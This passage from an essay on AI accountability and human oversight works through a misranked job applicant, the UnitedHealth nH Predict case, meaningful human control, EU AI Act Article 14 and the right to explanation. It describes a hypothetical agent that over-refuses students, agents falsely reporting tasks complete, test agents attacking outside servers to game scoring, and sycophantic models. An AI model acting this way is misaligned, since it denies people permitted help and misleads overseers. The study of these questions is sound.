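| Whether the misread grade changed her result | Yes | Yes | Rarely: the vendor can correct the grade and run her file again |
| What each person knew or should have known | Yes | Only if the law requires fault | Partly: emails and test reports show what people knew, but not always what a better test would have found |
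| Which part of the system went wrong, and why | Often | Mainly to divide the bill | Often |
| How much she lost | No | Yes | No |
| Whom the law or a contract obliges to pay | No | Yes | No |

The fourth row can be difficult for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose April would have been one of five equally good people at interview, and the job was worth €40,000 more to her than her next best option. A court that compensates for lost chances might award her a fifth of that, €8,000, while one that compensates only for losses that were more likely than not would award nothing.

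Opacity causes the most trouble in the third row. If April's rank rises when someone enters her grade on the American scale, the likely cause is the software that misread it. If her rank stays low, the network may have learned to mark down German diplomas, and then it matters where it learned this. The source could be the company's own past decisions, the general-purpose model the vendor started from, or something the vendor did in training. Retraining the system without each of these in turn might identify the source, but with a large model that could cost far more than April's claim is worth. Understanding the network would help a great deal here.

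A legislature can decide how far compensation depends on such understanding. If the law holds the vendor and the company each liable for the whole sum, April can collect from either and leave the two to argue about the cause. The drawback is that careful companies pay as much as careless ones, at least until their insurers learn to tell them apart. But a statute cannot make the file-reading team guilty, so people who want to blame the right person still have to find out what that person did and knew.

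In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, little of the dispute may be about the model itself. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes one such case, a class action that families of deceased patients filed in 2023 against UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied care that physicians had approved. They also allege that the insurer knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because it expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict served only as a guide and never determined coverage.

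The two sides disagree mostly about whether the staff who decided on coverage felt free to depart from the tool's output, and what managers had heard about its errors. Internal messages and staff testimony can show this even if nobody works out how nH Predict arrives at a number. Checking the alleged error rate also requires records, because the rate among the few patients who appeal could be very different from the rate among all patients, and the tool's weights would not reveal either.

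A company could pay April €8,000, dismiss the manager and still go on misreading German grades, because neither compensation nor blame repairs the system. Buijsman points out that people also use accountability to improve how decisions are made, and that outside AI they usually rely on explanations to choose the right changes. The third row of the table matters most for this purpose, so the strongest reason to understand the network after a harm may be to protect later applicants.

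### When explanations move the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations given after a decision may make responsibility harder to trace in two ways, even though explanations are supposed to make it easier.

An explanation can make the system look like a culprit. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons and attitudes behind their conduct. A system that explains why it rejected April appears to have reasons, so people may blame the system and overlook its developers. An explanation can also give the people affected by a decision the false impression that they controlled the result. Lima and colleagues call these people "patients", to distinguish them from the "users" who operate the system. If the company tells April that she would have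 got an interview with a certificate and three more months of work, her rejection starts to look like her own doing. Lima and colleagues add that developers could exploit both effects.

Their evidence for the first effect is indirect. They cite studies in which people blamed algorithms for harm. In one, an AI system that made bail decisions received about as much blame as a human judge. But people blamed the algorithms whether or not the systems explained themselves, so these results don't show that explanations add to the blame. An experiment that showed two groups the same harmful decision, but explained it to only one, would test the claim more directly. People can also blame several parties at once, so blaming the machine need not mean excusing its makers.

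The argument about the people affected is more convincing, because it does not depend on how much people blame a machine. The company's sentence describes a change to April's application and keeps the scoring rule fixed. The company could instead send her the sentence "You would have been invited if we had ignored your career gap and set the threshold at 2.4", which is the same kind of statement and is also true under the invented rule.

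So whether an explanation shifts blame towards April or towards the company depends largely on who selects it. Lima and colleagues consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use, but they prefer models that people can understand directly and want firm regulation to stop developers from escaping responsibility. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) also argues that explanations of models leave it to individuals to understand and challenge them. Most people have little interest in how a model works, and studying it may distract them from the organisation's part in the decision.

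### A claim that accountability is impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no scheme for assigning responsibility to individual members of a group can satisfy four requirements:

- *Attributability*: members are responsible only for outcomes that they helped to cause.
- *Foreseeability bound*: a member's share of responsibility cannot exceed her ability to predict the outcome.
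- *Non-vacuity*: for every type of outcome, at least one member has a share that is more than trivial.
- *Completeness*: the members' shares add up to the whole responsibility for every type of outcome.

The theorem applies to groups in which humans and AI agents influence each other in a loop. The research leader and her Secretary Agent form such a loop, because her instructions affect what it does, and what it shows her affects her next instructions. The autonomy threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest such loop, so for these two it is 0.5. A simplified calculation gives the same figure. If the agent's autonomy is 0.6, and each member can therefore foresee at most 0.4 of what happens, the two can carry at most 0.8 of the responsibility between them. That leaves 0.2 unassigned, so completeness fails, as it does whenever autonomy exceeds 0.5.

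The problem comes from imposing the second and fourth requirements together. It is reasonable to limit blame by what people could foresee, but shares of blame need not add up to a fixed total. If everyone took proper care, there may be less blame to assign, as with Matthias's vehicle lost in a Martian sandstorm. Compensation does need to reach a fixed total, because April's €8,000 must come from somewhere, but the law often makes people pay for harm they could not have predicted. A single scheme for both blame and compensation may well be impossible, but two separate schemes would be possible, and the theorem gives no reason to want only one.

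The definition of autonomy also limits what the theorem covers. Tibebu and Shemtaga define it as how often the agent acts outside the range its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of hers. An action counts as approved unless she would hardly ever choose it herself. With ten possible actions, the cut-off is a 5% probability that she would choose it. For the product to exceed the threshold of 0.5, both quantities must exceed 0.5, so more than half the agent's actions must be ones she would almost never choose. The Secretary Agent is far below this threshold because each of its refusals has a decent justification, yet the week as a whole goes badly. Anyone who keeps running an agent above the threshold can foresee a good deal of trouble.

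Tibebu and Shemtaga say that oversight, transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility "at a fixed autonomy level". That qualification matters because, by their definition, an agent's autonomy falls as its supervisor's beliefs come to match the agent's, and useful transparency would bring that about. Their experiments on 3,000 simulated groups confirm the mathematics under the same assumptions, but are not evidence about real organisations. They acknowledge that their result is more conditional than Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, and they leave room for arrangements that hold several parties liable together.

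*No One to Blame* (2026) addresses a similar question without a proof, drawing on earlier literature and 27 expert interviews. It examines when accountability for AI cannot be achieved "regardless of effort", partly so that nobody has to answer for what they could not have controlled. This aim is sensible and guards against moral crumple zones. But interviews are better at finding obstacles than at showing that no effort would remove them.

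### When many agents act together

A large group of agents makes it harder to say why a harm happened, but not necessarily who has to answer for it. Suppose a developer tests the cybersecurity skills of 1,000 AI agents, and 600 of them attack another company's servers. The developer's logs record what each agent did and the 60,000 messages the agents sent each other. Investigators want to know whether the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test or find out how it was scored.

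The logs are good evidence of which agents took part and what they did, but weaker evidence of motive. One person reading the messages at one minute each would need 25 working weeks, so any quick investigation has to rely on samples or sorting software. The agents' messages to each other may also leave out what drove them, as a chain of thought can. One motive may not fit all 600 agents, especially as the other 400 did not join.

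The two explanations at least predict different behaviour. Agents that wanted the answers should have lost interest in the scoring once they had them, while agents that wanted to understand the scoring should have kept looking. A claim about motive is stronger if it passes a test like this than if it only summarises what the agents wrote.

Whatever the motive, the developer is the obvious actor for any forum to question, because it built the agents and ran the test. An outside research group could investigate and publish its findings, but without the power to impose consequences it would only partly meet Bovens's definition of a forum.

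The motive matters more for blame and for prevention. If the agents were trying to work out how the test was scored, one should ask whether the developer ought to have expected the test to encourage that. Whether the developer was careless depends on what its staff knew about such behaviour beforehand. The number of agents involved does not settle this, or what the developer might owe the company its agents attacked. That liability depends more on the cost of the damage and the applicable law than on their motive.

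### A duty to explain without the records

A developer that tests its own agents has the logs, but many organisations that use AI have much less information. April will complain to the company that rejected her. The company has her rank, but the vendor may hold everything that explains it, including the version of the network that ran that day and the text the software extracted from her diploma. If the vendor has since replaced that version and deleted it, nobody can run her file through it again, and the first row of the table, where opacity hardly mattered, becomes as hard as the third.

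*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) says that accountability requires understanding suited to the person's responsibility, along with access to evidence, the authority to decide and a chance to respond. By this standard, the company can employ someone who understands ranking systems perfectly and still be unable to account for April's rejection. Its contract could require the vendor to keep each application as the system received it, the output, and a working copy of every version of the system used. The company would have to keep its own records of what the manager saw and how long he spent on it. Storing all this costs money and creates a privacy risk for applicants, so the records should have a deletion date, set after the deadline for complaints.

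Records are sometimes missing on purpose. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* observes that organisations routinely resist scrutiny by saying that a system is too complex or its details are proprietary, which is sometimes true and sometimes a way of avoiding accountability. A forum often can't tell which, but it could still decide in advance who loses when the evidence is gone. Requiring the company to prove that the system read April's grades correctly would give it a reason to keep the file, whereas it does better by keeping nothing if she has to prove that the system misread them. That rule would be hard on a small employer whose vendor refuses to cooperate, but the employer, unlike April, chose the vendor and can negotiate over records before signing.

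## Meaningful human control

Good records help a company account for April's rejection afterwards, but many people also want someone who could have prevented it. The campaign group Article 36 gave this demand its usual name, "meaningful human control", in a 2013 report on British weapons, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*. Diplomats and engineers adopted the phrase before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered a definition that philosophers still build on. They wanted it to exclude cases where a person is merely present, such as a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

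### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base two conditions for meaningful human control on the two parts of Fischer and Ravizza's account of control: responsiveness to reasons and ownership of the decision. To adapt that account, they treat an AI system, together with the people and rules around it, as part of the way its users make decisions.

The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain stops a Wimbledon final and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. A viewer mistakes the replay for the live match, sees Federer win, and believes he is this year's champion. Federer does go on to win this year's match, so her belief is true, but she would have believed it even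 if he had lost, so she doesn't know it. Similarly, a system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The wolf classifier fails because it would also have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The hiring system fails for April because it reads German grades backwards, so worse grades would have given her a better rank.

The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its passenger would rather speed. Tracking also doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that if a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under her control and she is to blame.

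The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to meet both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. April's case could be similar. The vendor's engineer knows that the software can't read German grades and expects customers to check. The manager knows he answers for rejections but thinks the software reads everything.

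Naming somebody as responsible does not solve this problem. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Tracing would have required not only designating the safety driver as responsible but also giving the driver suitable training and a car that made it feasible to act in time.

### Near and distant reasons

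Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later sorted reasons by how close they are to the action. A *proximal* reason bears on one immediate action, such as sending a draft. A *distal* reason is a plan, value or norm that covers many actions, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. Baum and colleagues apply this distinction to AI agents.

The Secretary Agent tracks some near reasons well. If the Tuesday slot had been free, it would have accepted the student. But it does not track the research leader's commitment to mentoring. If she had cared nothing about mentoring, it would have refused the same students because the same slots were full. It also does not track whether she wants the manuscripts to circulate, because it would have forwarded them to the same colleagues if she had been happy for it to do so.

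It is less clear whether the case meets the tracing condition. The research leader knows that her students can hold her to account and how the agent treats a typical message, but she doesn't know the overall pattern of its refusals. Since the condition requires only that she be *in a position* to understand this pattern, much depends on whether she could see it in the agent's logs and has time to read them. The provider's engineers may know that the agent weighs requests one at a time, but they don't know about her students.

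Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest resolving conflicts by following a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her automated car herself. The car lets her until she fails to slow down for an obstruction, and then takes over, because getting home safely is the more distant reason. Under this rule, the Secretary Agent would send a requested manuscript only if doing so respected confidentiality. The rule doesn't help when two distant reasons conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

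### How much understanding tracing requires

Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves, or whether someone must have expert knowledge of its inner logic. He says the theory deliberately leaves this open so that designers can adapt it to different settings. Liu and Xu are more demanding and hold that people must understand how the system makes its decisions. If that means following a deep network's computation from input to output, hardly any such network is under meaningful control. Santoni de Sio himself has since written that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

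The 2018 paper's main example favours a modest reading. It uses a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law on that battlefield, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. A general could assess all of these without knowing how the software works internally. Even the modest reading is demanding, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can properly assess so much in practice.

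The hiring manager is different because he acts on one recommendation at a time. Kozlovski accepts the argument that someone who follows unexplained advice may be unable to answer for any discrimination hidden in it. So the understanding a person needs seems to depend on what they decide. Someone deciding whether to use a system at all needs to know where it fails, while someone deciding on its individual recommendations may also need the reasons behind them.

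*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) adapts both conditions to scientific research and treats control as a matter of degree. This suits April's case too, because a manager who has learned about the German grades controls the hiring process better than one who hasn't, even if neither could explain the network. But a regulator would still have to decide how much control to require.

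The requirement that *one* person understand the agent can also be too weak. An engineer at the agent's provider might understand it perfectly and accept responsibility for it, yet never learn that students are being turned away and so be unable to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, but their formal definition mentions only understanding.

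### Whose reasons, and what happens when they run out

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity in the word "reasons". According to Baum and colleagues, he argues that a system must track normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates its users. A system that faithfully acted on a manager's dislike of foreign accents would fail this test. But Veluwenkamp also sees a difficulty with his proposal, because some normative reasons apply to everyone. If everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, a system's response to that reason doesn't show who controls the system.

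Baum and colleagues reply that the research leader's reasons come from her roles. She has a duty to mentor these students because she is their supervisor, whereas a journalist who writes to her has no such duty. The reply works in her case, but they concede that it limits the theory to cases in which somebody has a suitable role.

Kozlovski doubts that a system should always track good reasons. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The addict has a very bad reason for the trip, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One proposed solution is to limit in advance which reasons a system may respond to, so that a car would respond to road safety but not to the purpose of the trip.

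Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle a choice. Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary for lawyers would not decide the matter. April and another applicant might compare in the same way if she has more experience and he has better references. A ranking system still has to put one above the other, and no reason determines which. This problem seems manageable if the system can report that neither applicant is clearly better and leave the choice to the manager. If it shows only a rank, the manager can't see that there was a choice to make.

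### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. Systems for selecting job applicants normally count as high-risk. Depending on the circumstances, the design must enable the overseer to:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
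- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

This is close to the modest reading of tracing. The manager has to know what the system does well and badly, but the list does not clearly require him to know how the network arrived at April's rank. Article 14 also places its duties on the provider, who must make this understanding possible. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

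These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody has said exactly how companies should comply by December 2027 or who the overseer should be.

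A more specific account of effective oversight comes from Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that an overseer must meet four conditions. In the manager's case, they would be:

1. *Causal power*: he can actually change what happens to April's application.
2. *Epistemic access*: he knows enough about the system and the situation.
3. *Self-control*: he is able to decide and act as he intends, for example because he is not exhausted.
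4. *Fitting intentions*: he wants to reduce the risks, and is not just trying to clear the pile by five o'clock.

Article 14 mostly concerns the first two. The fourth is hard to legislate for, and a company can undermine it by paying the manager for speed.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, objects that Article 14 focuses on one human and one machine. She argues that overseers must understand both the system and the practical details of their own field, and that they learn much of this from other people. If the manager asked a recruiter who has worked in Germany, she might notice the problem with April's grades within a minute. Banks suspects that a confident score makes people less likely to ask. She also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, so a chatbot may be a poor substitute for another person. Her argument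 is plausible, but she does not measure how much such conversations improve oversight.

### Whether overseers catch errors

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.23 standard deviations). Adding explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but people tended to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better. Most of these studies predate today's language models, so they are better evidence about how people handle advice than about how any current system performs.

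In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help professionals notice a faulty system. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without help, but only about 62% of the time with advice from a deliberately biased model. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which could have revealed that it was relying on the wrong things. They were right about 64% of the time, and the small improvement over advice alone could have been due to chance.

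Training did not remove the problem in a later trial with a language model. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, a set of cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received sound advice scored about 85%, while those who received advice with errors planted in half of the cases scored about 73%. The trial was small, and its error rate was much higher than usual. Rarer errors do less damage but are also harder to stay alert for, so it is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the problem.

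Overseers may also look for ways to avoid tedious checking. McClune relays a September 2026 report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

Even an attentive overseer can make decisions worse. Suppose the hiring system makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. The manager corrects half of them but also wrongly overrules 5% of the 960 good ones. He fixes 20 recommendations and spoils 48, so the number of correct ones falls from 960 to 932. To improve on the system, he would have to spoil fewer than 20, or about 2% of the good ones. This would be much easier if he knew where the system was likely to err and took over only those cases, such as applicants with foreign diplomas. Understanding a system's limits can therefore make oversight worthwhile, but the experiments give little reason to think that attaching a standard explanation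 to every output will provide that understanding.

This count gives all errors equal weight, but oversight is often meant to prevent the worst ones. A company might reasonably accept a few more mediocre interviews to catch one case of discrimination.

### An overseer who may not have been free to disagree

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit allege that the people overseeing the nH Predict algorithm had little power. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying after about three weeks of therapy, and his family paid for his care until he died the following year.

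The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had projected. The complaint alleges the same, and also that staff who deviated risked losing their jobs. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, though staff would have more room in each case if the target applied to the average across many patients. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing.

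In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law took precedence over them. He allowed the other two, which are contract claims, to go ahead. They depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. A court assumes at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish any of them. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures do not show that the algorithm caused the rise.

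If the allegations are true, a better explanation of nH Predict would not have given the staff control. They could have understood why its estimate for Lokken was too short and still have followed it to keep their jobs. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they would have lacked causal power no matter how much epistemic access they had. McClune argues more broadly that the law requires someone who can override the system, while organisations penalise the person who does.

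### Rules beforehand, inspection afterwards

The research leader has all the authority she needs over the Secretary Agent, but she cannot use it on every step. If the agent handled 40 items an hour for eight hours, checking each for 30 seconds would take her two hours and forty minutes a day. Even then, she would probably approve each refusal to a student. A review at the end of the week would come too late for the people refused.

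Baum and colleagues take part of their solution from Thomas Sheridan's work on automated machinery. Sheridan divides a supervisor's job into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is hard to sustain because attention drifts, and the more a machine does by itself, the less of its activity a person can watch. Baum and colleagues therefore move most of the supervisor's work to the time before and after the agent acts, an approach they call *anticipatory oversight*.

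Managers have long delegated to people in this way, by setting goals and judging results. But a human secretary learns from colleagues and conversation that students matter to this research leader. The leader can't assume that an AI agent has learned this, so she has to write it down. Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content.

| Content | What it settles | Example for the Secretary Agent |
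|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first | Keep the correspondence moving, but put students before journalists |
| Boundaries | What it may and may not do | Do not send unpublished manuscripts outside the research group |
| Considerations | Values that guide cases the rules don't settle | A student's request still matters if it comes late |
| Escalation conditions | When it must stop and ask | Ask before refusing a third student in one week |

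In the last row, a person steps back in at points she chose beforehand. These points can also depend on a pattern across several steps, which step-by-step approval never takes into account. With the condition in that row, the research leader would learn about the refusals after two students instead of at the end of the week.

The agenda can't be a complete list of rules, because new facts can create exceptions to any rule. For example, she may want the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, but not when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. She therefore revises the agenda repeatedly. She can test a draft on simulated messages, let the agent work, and then inspect what it did. She may find commitments she had never put into words, or cases where the agent had to choose between two values because she had not ranked them.

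This requires her to understand the agent's actions well enough to compare a week of them with her agenda, though she doesn't need to know how its network works. Her changes must also reliably alter its behaviour. Baum and colleagues say that even a million correct justifications would fail this requirement if no human could read them. The agent's own summary may not be enough either, so she needs logs that the agent doesn't write itself. Baum and colleagues cite a study of agents in live use that found some reported tasks as complete when they weren't.

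Anticipatory oversight can fail in four ways. The research leader may leave something important out of the agenda, or skip the inspection. The software may turn a considered preference into a crude rule, or the agent may not follow it. Baum and colleagues hold her responsible for the first two failures and the provider mainly responsible for the last two. They think current agents probably do not meet their technical requirements, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses that depend on them. They also argue that their proposal is compatible with Article 14, which would apply to an agent that selected job applicants but probably not to one that only arranged meetings.

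One objection is that these practices produce an illusion of control. An organisation can write an agenda, keep logs and hold weekly reviews without changing anything the agent does. The documents might make matters worse by satisfying an auditor who would otherwise have asked harder questions.

Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal cannot prevent this illusion, and claim only that it makes the illusion easier to detect. People can see the difference between an agenda that gives reasons and a box-ticking form, or between an inspection of the whole week and a pile of records. Baum and colleagues also defend a strict form of answerability, under which the research leader remains answerable to her students whether or not she did the paperwork.

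This reply is fair but leaves detection to someone else. The tracking condition suggests a test: an auditor could delete the line about students from a copy of the agenda and run the same week of messages through the agent again. If it refuses the same students, the line had no effect on those refusals. The auditor could also count how often an inspection led to a revision. A year of weekly reviews without a change would suggest either that the first draft was very good or that the reviewers were not looking closely.

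### Weapons

The same choice between controlling each action and setting limits beforehand divides opinion on autonomous weapons. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that humans can exercise control at a distance, but object that following a procedure does not guarantee that the commander understands the weapon.

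Official texts call for roughly the modest kind of understanding. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons calls for training that ensures operators and commanders understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. Dozens of states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI from the same year, which is not legally binding. It says that personnel should understand such systems well enough to make judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

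States have discussed an international agreement on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons altogether. Under such a ban, operators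 could use an autonomous weapon only if they could anticipate what it would do.

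## What people subject to AI decisions are owed

A good overseer might have saved April from rejection, but she had no say in who oversaw the hiring system or how closely. Some philosophers think the company also owes her an explanation she can use. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the most developed argument for this.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge or the rules. She sees something similar in Washington, D.C., which introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used the scores in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers it fired could find nobody to explain why.

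What these people lacked, she says, is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within a system of rules. It has three parts:

- *Representation* is having an informed say in what the rules are. American agencies publish their reasons for a proposed rule when they ask for comments, because someone who hears only the question "Should internet providers treat all data equally?" may not know what to consider.
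- *Agency* looks ahead. People adapt to the rules to reach their goals, for example by spending years on a qualification.
- *Accountability* looks back. People get decision-makers to correct mistakes and unfairness.

Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that have power over them and that they can't reasonably avoid.
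2. Opaque decision-making threatens this interest.
3. Explanations of the rules, and of the reasons for them, protect it better than the alternatives.
4. The cost of providing these explanations is tolerable.
5. So people have a right to them.

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from Scanlon, who sees a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. A burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject an arrangement that imposes it. Her argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy, whether or not it uses AI.

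### What April needs to reapply

For her next application, April needs what Vredenburgh calls a causal explanation. It consists of the rule and some general facts about what tends to produce the results the rule is meant to reward, rather than the history of her own rejection. The company might tell April that it looks for people who will do well in their first year, that it counts the certificate for this reason, and that practice with certain software also helps. She could then work on becoming better at the job. Someone who knows only which entries raise the score may try to improve those instead, like a university that builds sports facilities to climb a ranking without making its students any better off.

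A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have needed the certificate and three more months of work", gives April a more definite target. But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that such advice assumes that decisions elsewhere in her life don't matter, although a year off work to earn the certificate would give her a second career gap. It assumes that the model stays the same and that more of a desirable quality never lowers her chances, but a network could mark people down as overqualified after ten years' experience. It also assumes that the decision is a simple yes or no. If the company interviews only the five best applicants, April's chances depend on who else applies, and they may not improve if everyone follows the same advice.

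Barocas and colleagues also point out that such explanations are supposed to respect April's autonomy, yet the company has to decide which advice is best for her. To decide well, it would have to pry further into her life.

### What she needs to contest the decision

To challenge the decision, April needs to know both that the company deducted half a point for her career gap and why it counts gaps at all. Vredenburgh calls the second a normative explanation.

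Evidence of unfairness may not be enough without an explanation, because many people would not know how to use it. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. He had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. That was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint, but his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known what to do. An applicant who learns that an employer used her credit score may not realise that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. But if the company has to tell April that it counts gaps because people with gaps leave sooner, she can ask for the evidence.

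This would not reveal that the system misread her grades. Vredenburgh answers that people can often find mistakes in their own cases once they know the general method. The Australian government, for example, looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would seem to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and therefore to owe money for benefits she received while she had no income. When campaigners publicised the method, people could see that it was wrong about them.

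April could do the same if the company told her that the system treats higher numbers as better grades, because she knows that her German average of 1.2 is excellent. It would be too vague to help if the company told her only that good grades raise her rank. Vredenburgh asks only for functional transparency in Creel's sense, but if the software had lost April's degree on upload, she would also need a copy of what the system received.

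### How much is at stake, and whether machines are special

Vredenburgh qualifies her view in ways that weaken April's claim. She takes no position on how far employers in general must explain their decisions, and she thinks a single rejection usually matters less than a refusal of credit. She allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits rather than harms or entitlements, as long as applicants are equally well placed to compete. On this view, the company may have to justify its practice to April only if there is evidence of unfairness.

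Under a rule of thumb that regulators use to apply American discrimination law, a hiring procedure looks suspect if one group's success rate is 80% or less of the most successful group's. If the system invites 10% of men and 7% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the employer has to justify the procedure.

The stakes are higher if many employers buy the same ranking system, because an applicant rejected by one is then likely to be rejected by the others. Vredenburgh similarly says that personalised explanations of credit decisions matter less if banks have to use several different scoring models.

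Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and agency*, base the right on a person's capacity to deliberate. They hold that people have a general moral right to an explanation when someone makes a choice that significantly affects them and they don't understand it. Their *symmetry thesis* is that this right applies whether or not a machine was involved. April would have had just as good a claim if the manager had rejected her on a hunch.

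In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk gives reasons to treat machines differently. Automation can remove the official people could have argued with, and its advice is less likely to make sense to them. People who follow the advice also start to behave more as the model predicts, which makes the model more accurate and harder to reform. These are good reasons to expect more unexplained decisions from machines and to worry more about them, but they don't refute the symmetry thesis, because a bureaucracy that refused to talk to anyone would give people much the same grounds for complaint.

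### Whether explanations are necessary

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider three popular versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on *public reason* (roughly, the idea that those in power owe citizens reasons they can all accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its supporters want.

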